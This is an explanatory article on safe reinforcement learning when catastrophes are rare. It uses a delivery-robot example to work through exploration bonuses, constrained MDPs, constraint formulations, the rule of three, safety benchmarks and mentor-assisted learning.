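# Safe reinforcement learning when catastrophes are rare: exploration bonuses and cautious model-based planning

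## Background: exploration, learned models and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Researchers have used it to play Go, control robots and cool data centres. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain outcomes, such as a collision or a wrecked machine, and stricter versions require this even while the agent is learning. This is hard because a trial-and-error learner usually discovers that an action is bad by taking it. That is tolerable for most mistakes but not for a catastrophe, which is an outcome so bad or irreversible that it is unacceptable even once during learning.

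*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the harm and undesirable behaviour caused by an algorithm's learning process.

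Engineers often rely on hand-written safety rules. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot helicopter programmed to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubted that anyone could list everything that might go wrong for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. A more general approach gives the agent a bonus for exploring what it does not yet know, so that it learns quickly, and has it plan cautiously inside a learned model of its environment to avoid disasters along the way.

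### States, rewards and policies

At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (e.g. a robot's position and battery charge) and chooses an *action*. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the task, after which the environment resets. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, and the agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward.

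Many methods multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent prefers the 15-step path. At γ = 0, the agent considers only its next reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

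Discounting reduces the weight an agent gives to distant catastrophes. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 10,000 that is 500 steps away is discounted to about 66, so an agent with an ordinary discount factor can accept a distant disaster in exchange for a modest gain now.

### The delivery robot

A simple hypothetical example illustrates most of the difficulties. A delivery robot makes one trip a day, and each day is an episode with a single decision about which of two routes to take. The long route is safe and gives a reward of 1. The short route gives a reward of 2, but each trip has a 1/1,000 probability of a catastrophe, which carries a penalty of 10,000.

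Catastrophes on the short route cause an average loss of 10,000/1,000 = 10 a day, so its expected daily reward is 2 − 10 = −8, compared with 1 for the long route. Yet the short route yields twice the reward of the long route on 999 days out of 1,000. It would be the better choice only if its daily risk of catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000, which would make the expected loss smaller than the extra point of reward. The robot has none of these numbers when it starts.

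### Why agents explore

Suppose the robot's initial estimate for both routes is 0, and it happens to take the long route on the first day and receives a reward of 1. If it follows a *greedy* policy, which always picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will take the long route every day and never learn about the short one. The robot is lucky that the long route is the better choice here. In a neighbouring town where the short route is harmless, the same policy would earn one point less than it could every day, and the robot could not tell the two towns apart because its records would be identical in both. An agent that never explores can therefore settle on a poor policy and have no data showing that it is poor.

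The simplest remedy is an *ε-greedy* policy, which takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. But a little exploration leaves this robot worse off than none. With ε = 0.1 and two routes, the robot takes the route it currently rates lower on 5 days in 100. Its first trip by the short route will almost certainly be uneventful and yield a reward of 2. The robot then rates this dangerous route higher and takes it on 95 days in 100 until a catastrophe corrects its estimate, after roughly a thousand days on average.

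Random exploration is also wasteful, since much of it goes to actions whose results the agent already knows. An *exploration bonus*, or intrinsic reward, is extra reward for visiting states or trying actions about which the agent is uncertain. In the simplest form that Murphy describes, the bonus is large when the agent has seldom tried an action in a given state, and the agent adds it to the regular reward. Give the robot a third route, through a park, which it has never used. A bonus of 3 for an untried route exceeds the known reward of 1, so the robot goes through the park. As the trips accumulate the bonus shrinks, and the robot goes back to whichever route has paid best. (The formulas for computing a bonus come later, with the methods that use them.)

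A plain exploration bonus does not distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. A robot gets the same bonus for exploring a park path as for exploring an unguarded railway crossing if it knows equally little about them. Amodei and colleagues made this objection to the common exploration methods of the time, which choose actions at random or treat unexplored actions as promising, without trying to avoid danger. They added that more sophisticated exploration might be even worse, because consistently pursuing a bad plan can do more harm than making scattered random moves.

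### Optimism and pessimism

Treating unexplored actions as promising is a form of *optimism*, which means acting as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow. *Pessimism* means acting as if they were as dangerous as the data allow. Suppose the robot's records are compatible with any daily risk on the short route between 0 and 1 in 100. An optimistic robot assumes the lowest risk, values the short route at 2 and takes it. A pessimistic robot assumes the highest risk, values the route at 2 − 100 = −98 and avoids it. The true value is −8, so the pessimistic robot chooses correctly here, although it overestimates the risk. It would take the short route only after its data had ruled out every risk of 1 in 10,000 or more.

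Optimism helps an agent gather information but tends to lead it into danger, while pessimism can keep it permanently on the first safe behaviour it finds. Recent methods therefore apply the two to different quantities. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that plans optimistically about unknown aspects of the environment's behaviour and pessimistically about the safety constraint. The agent seeks out unfamiliar situations, but only with policies that look safe under the worst-case interpretation of the evidence.

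### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) connects the growing interest in this distinction with the use of machine learning where safety matters. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data removes it. For example, the robot has never used the park path and does not know whether a flight of steps blocks it, but one trip is enough to find out. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which remains however much data the agent gathers. Someone who knew that the risk of an accident on the short route was exactly 1 in 1,000 still could not say whether one would happen tomorrow.

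The border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, points out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. If the catastrophe on the short route happens only when a lorry reverses out of a certain depot, a camera on the depot gate would let the robot predict much of what had looked like chance. The distinction is still clear enough to use for an agent with a fixed set of sensors.

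The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters when designing a bonus. An agent rewarded for every kind of unpredictability has a reason to keep returning to things that are merely random, from which it learns nothing further. For this reason, As and colleagues use only the model's epistemic uncertainty as the intrinsic reward. Rare catastrophes involve both kinds of uncertainty. Whether the accident happens on a particular day is aleatoric, but the robot's ignorance of how often it happens is epistemic, and that ignorance makes the short route look attractive.

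### Learning a model and planning in it

*Model-free* methods learn values or a policy directly from experience, without estimating how the environment works, and they tend to need a great deal of experience. Murphy cites Rainbow, a model-free method for Atari video games, which uses millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a standard that people reach in minutes. OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Collecting this much experience is usually infeasible on a physical machine, though it can be done in a simulator with enough computation.

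*Model-based* methods first fit a *learned model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then use it to choose actions. When the model is a large neural network, researchers call it a world model. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) gives the usual argument for learning a model, which is that it lets the agent avoid wasteful repetition of steps in the environment. If the robot has learned on one day that a bridge leads to the market and on another that the market leads to the station, it can infer a route from the bridge to the station that it has never driven.

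The basic operation is the *rollout*. From some starting state, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. The resulting imaginary episode takes computing time but no real experience. Rollouts have two main uses. In *decision-time planning*, also known as model predictive control, the agent searches over many possible futures from its present state, takes the first action of the best one, observes what really happens and plans again. In *background planning*, the agent trains its policy on imaginary episodes and can then act without searching. Searching at every step is much slower, but it lets a designer change the reward or the constraints without retraining the model. Murphy notes that this suits exploration bonuses in particular, because they change whenever the agent's knowledge changes.

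A model can guide exploration too. Moerland and colleagues' survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes under "model-based exploration" methods that plan over the model to better decide where to explore. A robot with a model can plan a route to an unfamiliar district three turns away, whereas an ε-greedy robot would have to reach it by three random choices in a row.

### Adding a safety constraint

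So far we have treated the catastrophe as a large negative reward, whose size the designer must choose. The robot's choice of route depends on that size. With a penalty of 10,000, the short route is worth −8. If the penalty were 500, the short route would be worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a robot that maximised its reward without any error would choose it despite the risk of catastrophe.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, keeps the two concerns apart. Besides the reward r there is a separate cost c, and the designer sets a budget d for its expected total. In the version that As and colleagues use, with episodes of T steps, the quantities for a policy π are

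J_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ]

J_c(π) = E[ c(s_0, a_0) + c(s_1, a_1) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ]

where E stands for the expected value over the randomness in the environment. The problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

For a navigating robot, the reward could be the negative distance to the destination and the cost could be 1 for each collision. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping reward and cost separate stops an agent from getting high reward through harmful behaviour, since no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the cost budget.

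Suppose the delivery robot's reward is 1 for the long route and 2 for the short one, and each catastrophe has a cost of 1. Then J_c is 0 for the long route and 0.001 for the short one. With a budget of d = 0, only the long route is allowed. With d = 0.001, the short route is allowed too, and the optimal policy takes it every day because the reward no longer includes the damage. With d = 0.0005, the robot can choose between the routes by a fair coin toss each day, so a budget that looks strict can still allow behaviour the designer meant to prevent.

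J_c is an average, so a cost of 1 with probability 1/1,000 and a cost of 100 with probability 1/100,000 give the same value. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost still allows arbitrarily large and frequent violations. They instead require that, with high probability, no violation ever occurs. The CMDP is still the most common starting point in this literature, partly because much of the mathematics of ordinary MDPs applies to it.

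### Safe in the end, or safe all along

A CMDP defines what makes a policy good, but not how the agent may behave while learning such a policy. If the robot takes the short route for 3,000 days, suffers three catastrophes and learns from them to always take the long route, its final policy still meets a budget of zero.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many algorithms for CMDPs are safe only in this sense: they satisfy the constraint once learning has converged and may violate it before then. The stronger requirement applies to every policy that the agent actually runs. If π_n is the policy in episode n, then

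J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n = 0, 1, 2, …

with the expected cost calculated for the real environment, which the agent does not fully know. Reward receives gentler treatment. The usual measure is *regret*, the reward that the best permitted policy would have earned minus what the agent's own policies earn, and an agent may run up some regret while it learns. Wendl and colleagues locate the crux of safe exploration in this asymmetry: poor performance during learning is tolerable, whereas safety must hold in all episodes.

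An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot meet the stronger requirement, because its first action might be fatal. As and colleagues therefore assume that at least one policy is known to be safe before learning begins. For the delivery robot, that policy is to take the long route. The requirement still limits expected cost, so a robot could satisfy it in every episode under a budget of 0.001 and still have a catastrophe on the second day.

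### Two hopes and a worry

One hope behind the combined approach is that an exploration bonus lets the agent learn from less experience. This is reasonable, because a greedy planner with a single model may explore too little and random exploration repeats itself, while a bonus directs the agent to what it knows little about. But the size of the bonus needs care. Vignola and colleagues report that methods of this kind are often sensitive to their settings and can explore too much or stop too early. Their own algorithm replaces the bonus with a constraint that each episode must yield enough information. A bonus can also fade before the agent learns about a rare risk. If it fades after the robot has made thirty uneventful trips on the short route, the robot has quickly and correctly learned that an ordinary trip gives a reward of 2, but those trips contain almost no information about a risk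 of 1 in 1,000.

The other hope is that planning in a model lets the agent encounter disasters in simulation first. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn about danger in a simulator and then explore more conservatively in the real world, though they expected that some real exploration would always be necessary because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. Wendl and colleagues build on this idea by letting their agent try potentially unsafe behaviour in rollouts of its learned model. In the real environment, the agent switches to a known safe policy whenever the pessimistic estimate of cost reaches the budget.

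Both uses of the model depend on its being right about the danger, which is where it is most likely to be wrong. A planner may consult the model about states for which nobody has collected data. Murphy warns that predictions there can be unreliable and that the policy can learn the wrong thing. Suppose the robot has made 200 uneventful trips by the short route and estimates the risk by counting. Its estimate is 0 out of 200, so it can simulate a million days on the short route without a catastrophe, and each day will return a value of 2. More computing does not help, because the rollouts can only reproduce what the model contains. Caution does not necessarily help either, because an agent that avoids a dangerous place gathers no data there, and its model stays least accurate where an error would do the most harm.

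## Defining the catastrophe and counting the experience needed to detect it

A designer who wants an agent to avoid a catastrophe must express this goal as a mathematical requirement, and requirements that sound alike can permit very different behaviour. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven formulations and work out how they relate.

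The table applies five common forms to the delivery robot. Some concern individual steps, so we divide the short route into 100 steps and spread its risk of 1 in 1,000 evenly, which gives each step a risk of about 1 in 100,000. A catastrophe has a cost of 1 and ends the trip.

| Requirement | Formula | When it permits the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | maximise E[reward − λ × cost] | λ below 1,000 |
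| Expected-cost budget | E[total cost] ≤ d | d of 0.001 or more |
| Limit on the probability of ever failing | P(any step is unsafe) ≤ δ | δ of 0.001 or more for one day; 0.306 or more for a year |
| Constraint on every step | P(step t is unsafe) ≤ ξ for every t | ξ of 0.00001 or more |
| Product of survival probabilities | (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_100) ≥ 1 − δ | δ of 0.001 or more |

### How each form can hide a disaster

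The penalty λ is the amount of reward that offsets one catastrophe. For the robot, the smallest penalty that rules out the short route is 1/p, where p is the daily risk, so the designer must know the risk to choose the penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can check before training which penalty matches the intended level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

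With an expected-cost budget, the designer doesn't have to make this choice, though many algorithms for CMDPs still use a penalty internally. *Lagrangian* methods subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. But the budget limits only the average cost, so a policy with few minor accidents can meet it despite a small risk of catastrophe. Suppose the designer counts every unsafe contact as a cost of 1 and sets the budget d to 0.045. On the long route, the robot scrapes a kerb on 5 trips in 100, so its expected cost is 0.05, which is over budget. On the short route, it scrapes a kerb on 4 trips in 100 and has a catastrophe on 1 in 1,000, so its expected cost is 0.041, which is within budget. The robot must therefore take the short route, even though it could not be destroyed on the long one.

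A budget of d = 0 has no such gap. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of a positive cost is zero. In a pendulum experiment, As and colleagues use d = 0, with the cost defined as the amount by which the angular speed exceeds 6.

A limit on the probability of ever failing, which control theorists call a *joint chance constraint*, counts an episode as one failure however long the agent stays in danger. Wachi and colleagues relate it to the budget through Boole's inequality:

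P(any step is unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

If the robot rolls into a canal on 1 trip in 1,000 and lies there for 50 steps, the probability of failure is 0.001 and the expected number of unsafe steps per trip is 0.05. The expected number is never smaller than the probability, so a budget on unsafe steps is a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability of failure. This is useful because the probability is hard to handle directly, and most earlier work approximates it or makes extra assumptions.

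*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the conversion into the cost function. In an episode with T + 1 time steps, each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state costs −δ/(T+1). The deductions add up to δ over the episode, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total cost is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. By Boole's inequality, the probability of failing is then also at most δ. With a discount factor γ below 1, that probability can exceed δ by a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. Some policies meet the probability limit but still fail the cost constraint, as the robot in the canal would with δ = 0.001.

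A limit on the probability of catastrophe also needs a time period, because a small risk per episode can build up to near certainty over a robot's life. A robot that runs one episode a day, with a 0.1% risk in each, has a 30.6% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year and a 97% chance in ten years. Keeping the ten-year chance below 1% requires a daily risk below about 1 in 363,000.

Limits on single steps hide risk in the same way. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per step allows a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over a 100-step trip. The strictest version requires every step to be safe *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1, which rules out the short route and every other route that carries any risk. Wachi and colleagues warn that such requirements usually lower the reward, and if no route is perfectly safe, no policy satisfies them.

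Multiplying the survival probabilities shows how small risks build up, provided that each factor is the chance of surviving a step given survival so far. Multiplying unconditional probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose fog makes all ten of the robot's road crossings unsafe on 1 day in 100, and all ten are safe on other days. Each crossing is safe with probability 0.99, and 0.99^10 is about 0.904, but the robot gets through the whole day safely with probability 0.99. Wachi and colleagues multiply unconditional probabilities, but only to require that safety be certain. Dependence between steps doesn't matter in that case, because the product equals 1 only if every factor does.

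An agent can also obey a limit on total cost in every episode, rather than on average, by tracking the remaining budget and keeping the cost of each step within it. If the robot may scrape three kerbs in an episode and has scraped two, it may take only actions that are certain to cause at most one more scrape. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires such per-step limits to hold almost surely, even during training. The survey by Wachi and colleagues shows that most algorithms in the common open-source libraries offer no such guarantee during training.

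### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

All of these requirements assume that somebody has already marked the unsafe states or written a cost function. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem, because a mistake in the cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can. They reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards, and they expect a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" to carry over between tasks better than a reward function does.

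Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model in 2016 that starts from such judgements. Each episode produces a *transcript*, a record of the agent's observations and actions. An *oracle*, for example a quality-assurance analyst, reads transcripts and labels some of them catastrophic. The label should apply only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that one could expect it to cope with them. The agent cannot consult the oracle while it acts, because nobody has time to review each action. The whole run fails if it produces a single catastrophic transcript in the real environment. An algorithm's performance has two measures, the probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it earns if it does not fail.

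The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real environment. In principle, the designer can "harden" the agent before each episode by searching all possible environments for one in which it would produce a catastrophic transcript, adding that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until the search finds nothing. This process ends for a competent learning algorithm, but the search is exponentially large. Christiano suggested replacing the search with a second learner, an adversary that plays the environment and earns a reward for causing catastrophes. The agent starts a real episode only after surviving a set number of games against the adversary. The protection therefore depends on how well the adversary finds catastrophes, and it may miss one that the real environment contains.

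That is the *online* version, in which the agent learns while it acts, and it suits a robot that learns on public roads. In the *batch* version, which suits a robot that trains in a simulator, the agent first receives a large number of training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty. Only its reward and its probability of catastrophe at test time matter.

Christiano's model assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One commenter pointed out that this is a strong assumption if the oracle looks only at outcomes, because an environment could then produce the catastrophic outcome regardless of the agent's actions. Either the environment must have limits or the oracle must judge decisions. Suppose a meteorite hits the delivery robot on the long route. An oracle that looks at outcomes would call the trip a catastrophe, while one that judges decisions would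 not. (A related impossibility result, on agents that get no help, comes in the next section.)

### How many clean trips are enough

If each trip has an independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)^n. For the short route, with p = 1/1,000, a robot has a 90% chance of completing 100 trips without a catastrophe, a 37% chance of completing 1,000 and a 5% chance of completing 3,000, so a few hundred trips without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that a route is safe.

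The same formula gives the highest risk that a clean record leaves open. Choose p so that a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without a catastrophe, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true risk were 3/n or higher, n trials would all be free of catastrophe at most 5 times in 100. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

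By this rule, the robot that estimated its risk as 0 after 200 clean trips could still face a risk as high as 1.5%. The short route is worth taking only if p is below 1/10,000. Setting 3/n to 1/10,000 shows that the robot needs about 30,000 clean trips to establish that p is below this threshold, which would take about 82 years at one trip a day.

A route whose risk is below the break-even level will often fail this test. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 20,000, half the break-even level. The chance of 30,000 clean trips is only 22%, and the expected number of catastrophes over those trips is 1.5. For a 95% chance of a clean record, the risk would have to be about 1 in 585,000, nearly 60 times lower than the break-even level. A robot that has one catastrophe can still pass by completing about 47,000 trips in total without another, but if a single catastrophe is unacceptable, the experiment has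 already failed. Sharing the trips among 1,000 robots cuts the time to a month but leaves the expected number of catastrophes unchanged.

A designer therefore cannot show from real trials alone that a catastrophe is rare enough unless they are willing to accept some catastrophes during the trials. The rest of the evidence must come from other sources, such as a simulator, a physical argument or records of similar machines.

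### Learning from disasters that do no harm

A model based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's illustrates the benefit of a simulator. It is a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice among options, called arms, where one choice does not affect the next. The robot's daily choice of route is an example. In the exploration phase, the learner may choose catastrophic arms and see the results, because the choices are simulated or human overseers merely evaluate them. In the deployment phase that follows, it must commit to one arm that almost always avoids catastrophe.

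The payoff of an arm is R − C/τ, where R is the reward, C is the risk of catastrophe and τ is a small number called the risk tolerance. The robot's penalty of 10,000 corresponds to τ = 1/10,000. A standard bandit algorithm that samples ordinary situations needs a number of exploration steps proportional to

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

where K is the number of arms, b is the highest possible reward, δ is the permitted probability of error and ε is the permitted loss of payoff. With b = 2 the squared term is about 100 million for the robot. One commenter observed that the square is avoidable. A learner that tries an arm over and over to verify that it never causes a catastrophe needs a number of trials proportional to 1/τ, which matches the rule of three. Even so, 1/τ can be enormous.

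Two changes to the model remove this dependence. First, the learner draws some of its situations from a guess about where catastrophes happen, rather than from everyday life (a use of importance sampling, covered later with the methods for simulating rare events). Second, the learner caps the penalty at a(ε + b), where a is the largest factor by which the guess underestimates the share of catastrophes in any situation. The cap does no harm because an arm whose penalty reaches it is already worse than a safe arm, and the learner does not need to know how much worse. The squared term becomes (b + a(ε + b))². If the robot's guess is off by at most a factor of 10 and ε = 0.5, this is 27² = 729 instead of 100 million.

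The saving requires a guess that gives some weight to every situation in which any arm could cause a catastrophe. If the robot's designers never thought of ice, their guess gives ice no weight, the factor a is infinite and the saving disappears. The model also assumes that at least one arm carries no risk, that the learner knows how often each situation occurs in deployment, and that the exploration phase is harmless.

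A follow-up relaxes the division into phases and lets an opponent choose the rewards and risks at each step. At each step, the learner either explores, which shows it the result but earns nothing, or deploys, which earns the payoff without showing the result. Given suitable overestimates of how often it should check each arm, both its regret and its number of exploration steps grow at most in proportion to T^(5/6) over T steps, whatever the value of τ. Ignoring constants, the bound allows 100,000 exploration steps in the first million, or 10%, and this share falls slowly after that. According to the write-up, these overestimates would be very difficult to obtain, and a self-driving car, unlike many systems, cannot avoid catastrophe simply by doing nothing.

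### Three reasons why a catastrophe is rare

A good guess about where catastrophes happen has to account for why they are rare. In each of the following three cases, the delivery robot has a catastrophe on 1 trip in 1,000 and the expected cost is the same, but the cases require different kinds of evidence.

*Hidden place.* On 1 trip in 500, both of the robot's usual streets are closed and it uses an alley that ends at an unfenced loading dock. It drives over the edge half of those times. The danger is concentrated in a state the robot seldom reaches, so deliberate visits reveal it quickly. Five visits give a 97% chance of seeing at least one fall. An exploration bonus would send the robot to the alley early because the alley is unfamiliar, which is a good way to learn about the dock in a simulator but dangerous on a real street.

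A catastrophe can also be bad luck in a familiar place. The robot crosses a railway on every trip, and once in 1,000 crossings a wheel jams in the track. An exploration bonus does not help, because the robot already knows the crossing well. The robot can learn the risk only through repeated crossings, at the rate given by the rule of three, or from prior knowledge such as the manufacturer's records of jammed wheels.

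Some catastrophes are rare because they require a rare condition. For example, a bridge ices over on 1 day in 500, and on those days a robot slides into the river on half of its crossings. Exploring new places does not help the robot learn about the ice, because the ice depends on the weather. The robot has to keep crossing until the weather changes, or someone has to tell it about ice or simulate ice for it. If it has a thermometer, it can notice that today is unlike any day in its records and stay home. Without one, it cannot tell icy days from other days, so the accident seems random to it.

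The difference matters most when a company tests many robots at once. A fleet of 1,000 robots makes 30,000 trips in 30 days. For the jammed wheel, where each crossing carries an independent risk, those trips provide as much evidence as 82 years of driving by one robot. For the icy bridge, they provide only 30 days of evidence, and there is a 94% chance that none of those days has ice. When ice does come, about 500 robots go into the river on the same morning. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and take place under the conditions of later use, and 30,000 trips in June satisfy neither assumption.

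Curiosity about new states therefore helps detect only the hidden place. Detecting the jammed wheel or the ice requires repetition or prior knowledge, and for the ice, the repetitions must cover enough different days.

### What the standard benchmarks count as a cost

Researchers usually test safe reinforcement learning on simulated robots. The best-known set of tasks is Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues designed. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

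In Safety Gym, a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding five kinds of object: hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". By default, each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Hazards are circles on the floor with no physical effect, so the robot can drive through one, incurring a cost of 1 for each step inside. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022), which uses six of the tasks, gives the robot a fixed 1,000 steps to complete its task as many times as possible.

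Ray and colleagues limit the expected total cost per episode to a budget d, which the designer chooses. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses thresholds of 0.025 for the goal task and 0.02 for the button task. If these are rates per step, they allow 25 and 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. A catastrophe with a cost of 1 that happened in 1 episode in 1,000 would add only 0.001 to the expected total, or 1/25,000 of a budget of 25. Boole's inequality gives no protection either, because it limits the probability of failure to at most 25, and no probability exceeds 1.

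*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues add the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. This is an improvement because it counts accidents during learning, but they acknowledge that averaging over a long run can hide bad behaviour near its beginning.

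They trained PPO, a common model-free algorithm, with and without a Lagrangian penalty and averaged the results over 18 tasks. With the penalty, the cost rate was 24.5% of ordinary PPO's and the return was 24%. This is evidence that an agent can learn to reduce a frequent cost, but that it loses most of its return in doing so. An agent that still incurs about a quarter of the original cost is also far from meeting a standard under which one violation is too many.

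The Real-World RL suite adds safety constraints to standard simulated control tasks. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed these constraints for tasks that include balancing a pole on a cart and moving a humanoid body. The humanoid must keep its joints within certain angles, stay upright and limit the force on its feet. If it falls, it should preferably land on its backside. Each constraint is either met or violated, and *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) counts how often the agent violates each one throughout training. Lowering a setting called the safety coefficient toward 0 makes the task harder. On the cart task, violations cluster when the cart swings back and forth, so they are a routine part of the movement.

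The suite includes some conditions that could represent a disaster, but researchers don't have to use them. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) lists a "dangerous fall" constraint for a two-legged walker, but its experiments limit joint velocity instead. A budget can also count a large, brief violation the same as a small, long one. In As and colleagues' cart experiment, the cost at each step is the distance by which the cart strays more than 0.5 from the centre, and the budget is 0.75 per episode. The cart can use this up by going 0.25 too far for three steps or 0.01 too far for 75 steps. If the track ended in a cliff 0.6 from the centre, only the first would take the cart over the edge.

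Later benchmarks offer more variety within the same scheme. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) assigns a cost of 1 whenever a simulated robot exceeds a speed limit. *CRAX* (2026) assigns costs for entering hazards, moving too fast, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted region, all under an adjustable budget. Setting that budget to zero would make the test much stricter but would not make the dangers rare. An agent that meets hazards in every episode gets plenty of data about them, which an agent facing a rare catastrophe lacks.

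*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the catastrophe problem. It uses versions of the cart and walker tasks with constraints that the agent must never violate, and counts every failure during training. Its method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the established algorithms it was compared with, with similar or better control. If one of those algorithms failed 10,000 times in training, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 failures.

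## Giving the agent knowledge of danger before it acts

An agent that must never fail during training has to know something about danger before its first action. Suppose the delivery robot, with no experience yet, finds two unmarked doors. One opens onto a depot and the other onto an empty lift shaft, and its sensors cannot tell them apart. No learning algorithm can do better than choosing at random, because the robot can only find out which door is safe by going through one, which might destroy it.

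Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call avoiding catastrophe hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions. So they give the agent a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle, and work out how often the agent has to ask for help.

### How often an agent must ask for help

In each round t, the agent observes an input and either chooses an action or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T rounds is therefore a product:

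μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Standard online learning only requires the average regret per round to approach zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become infrequent. Here the total regret must approach zero as T grows. The number of queries must also grow more slowly than T, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

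To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. If π_m is the mentor's policy and x and x′ are two inputs, then

|μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some constant L. If the mentor brakes for a pram 3 metres away, braking is also nearly the best choice for a pram 3.1 metres away.

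Even with this assumption, worst-case regret in the general case approaches 1 for any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The proof constructs an environment in which the mentor's advice about one input helps only with nearby inputs. Suppose there are a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, L = 1, and an agent that makes 1,000 queries. The inputs are divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss in each decides which of two actions is safe. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section and a risk of 1/20,000 in the middle, which is the most that local generalisation allows. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from a query in one, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 of them and makes about 450,000 wrong choices.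 Each carries an average risk of 1/40,000, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. With a million sections instead, an agent could be wrong every time and still have about a 78% chance of survival, because each error would carry much less risk. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T.

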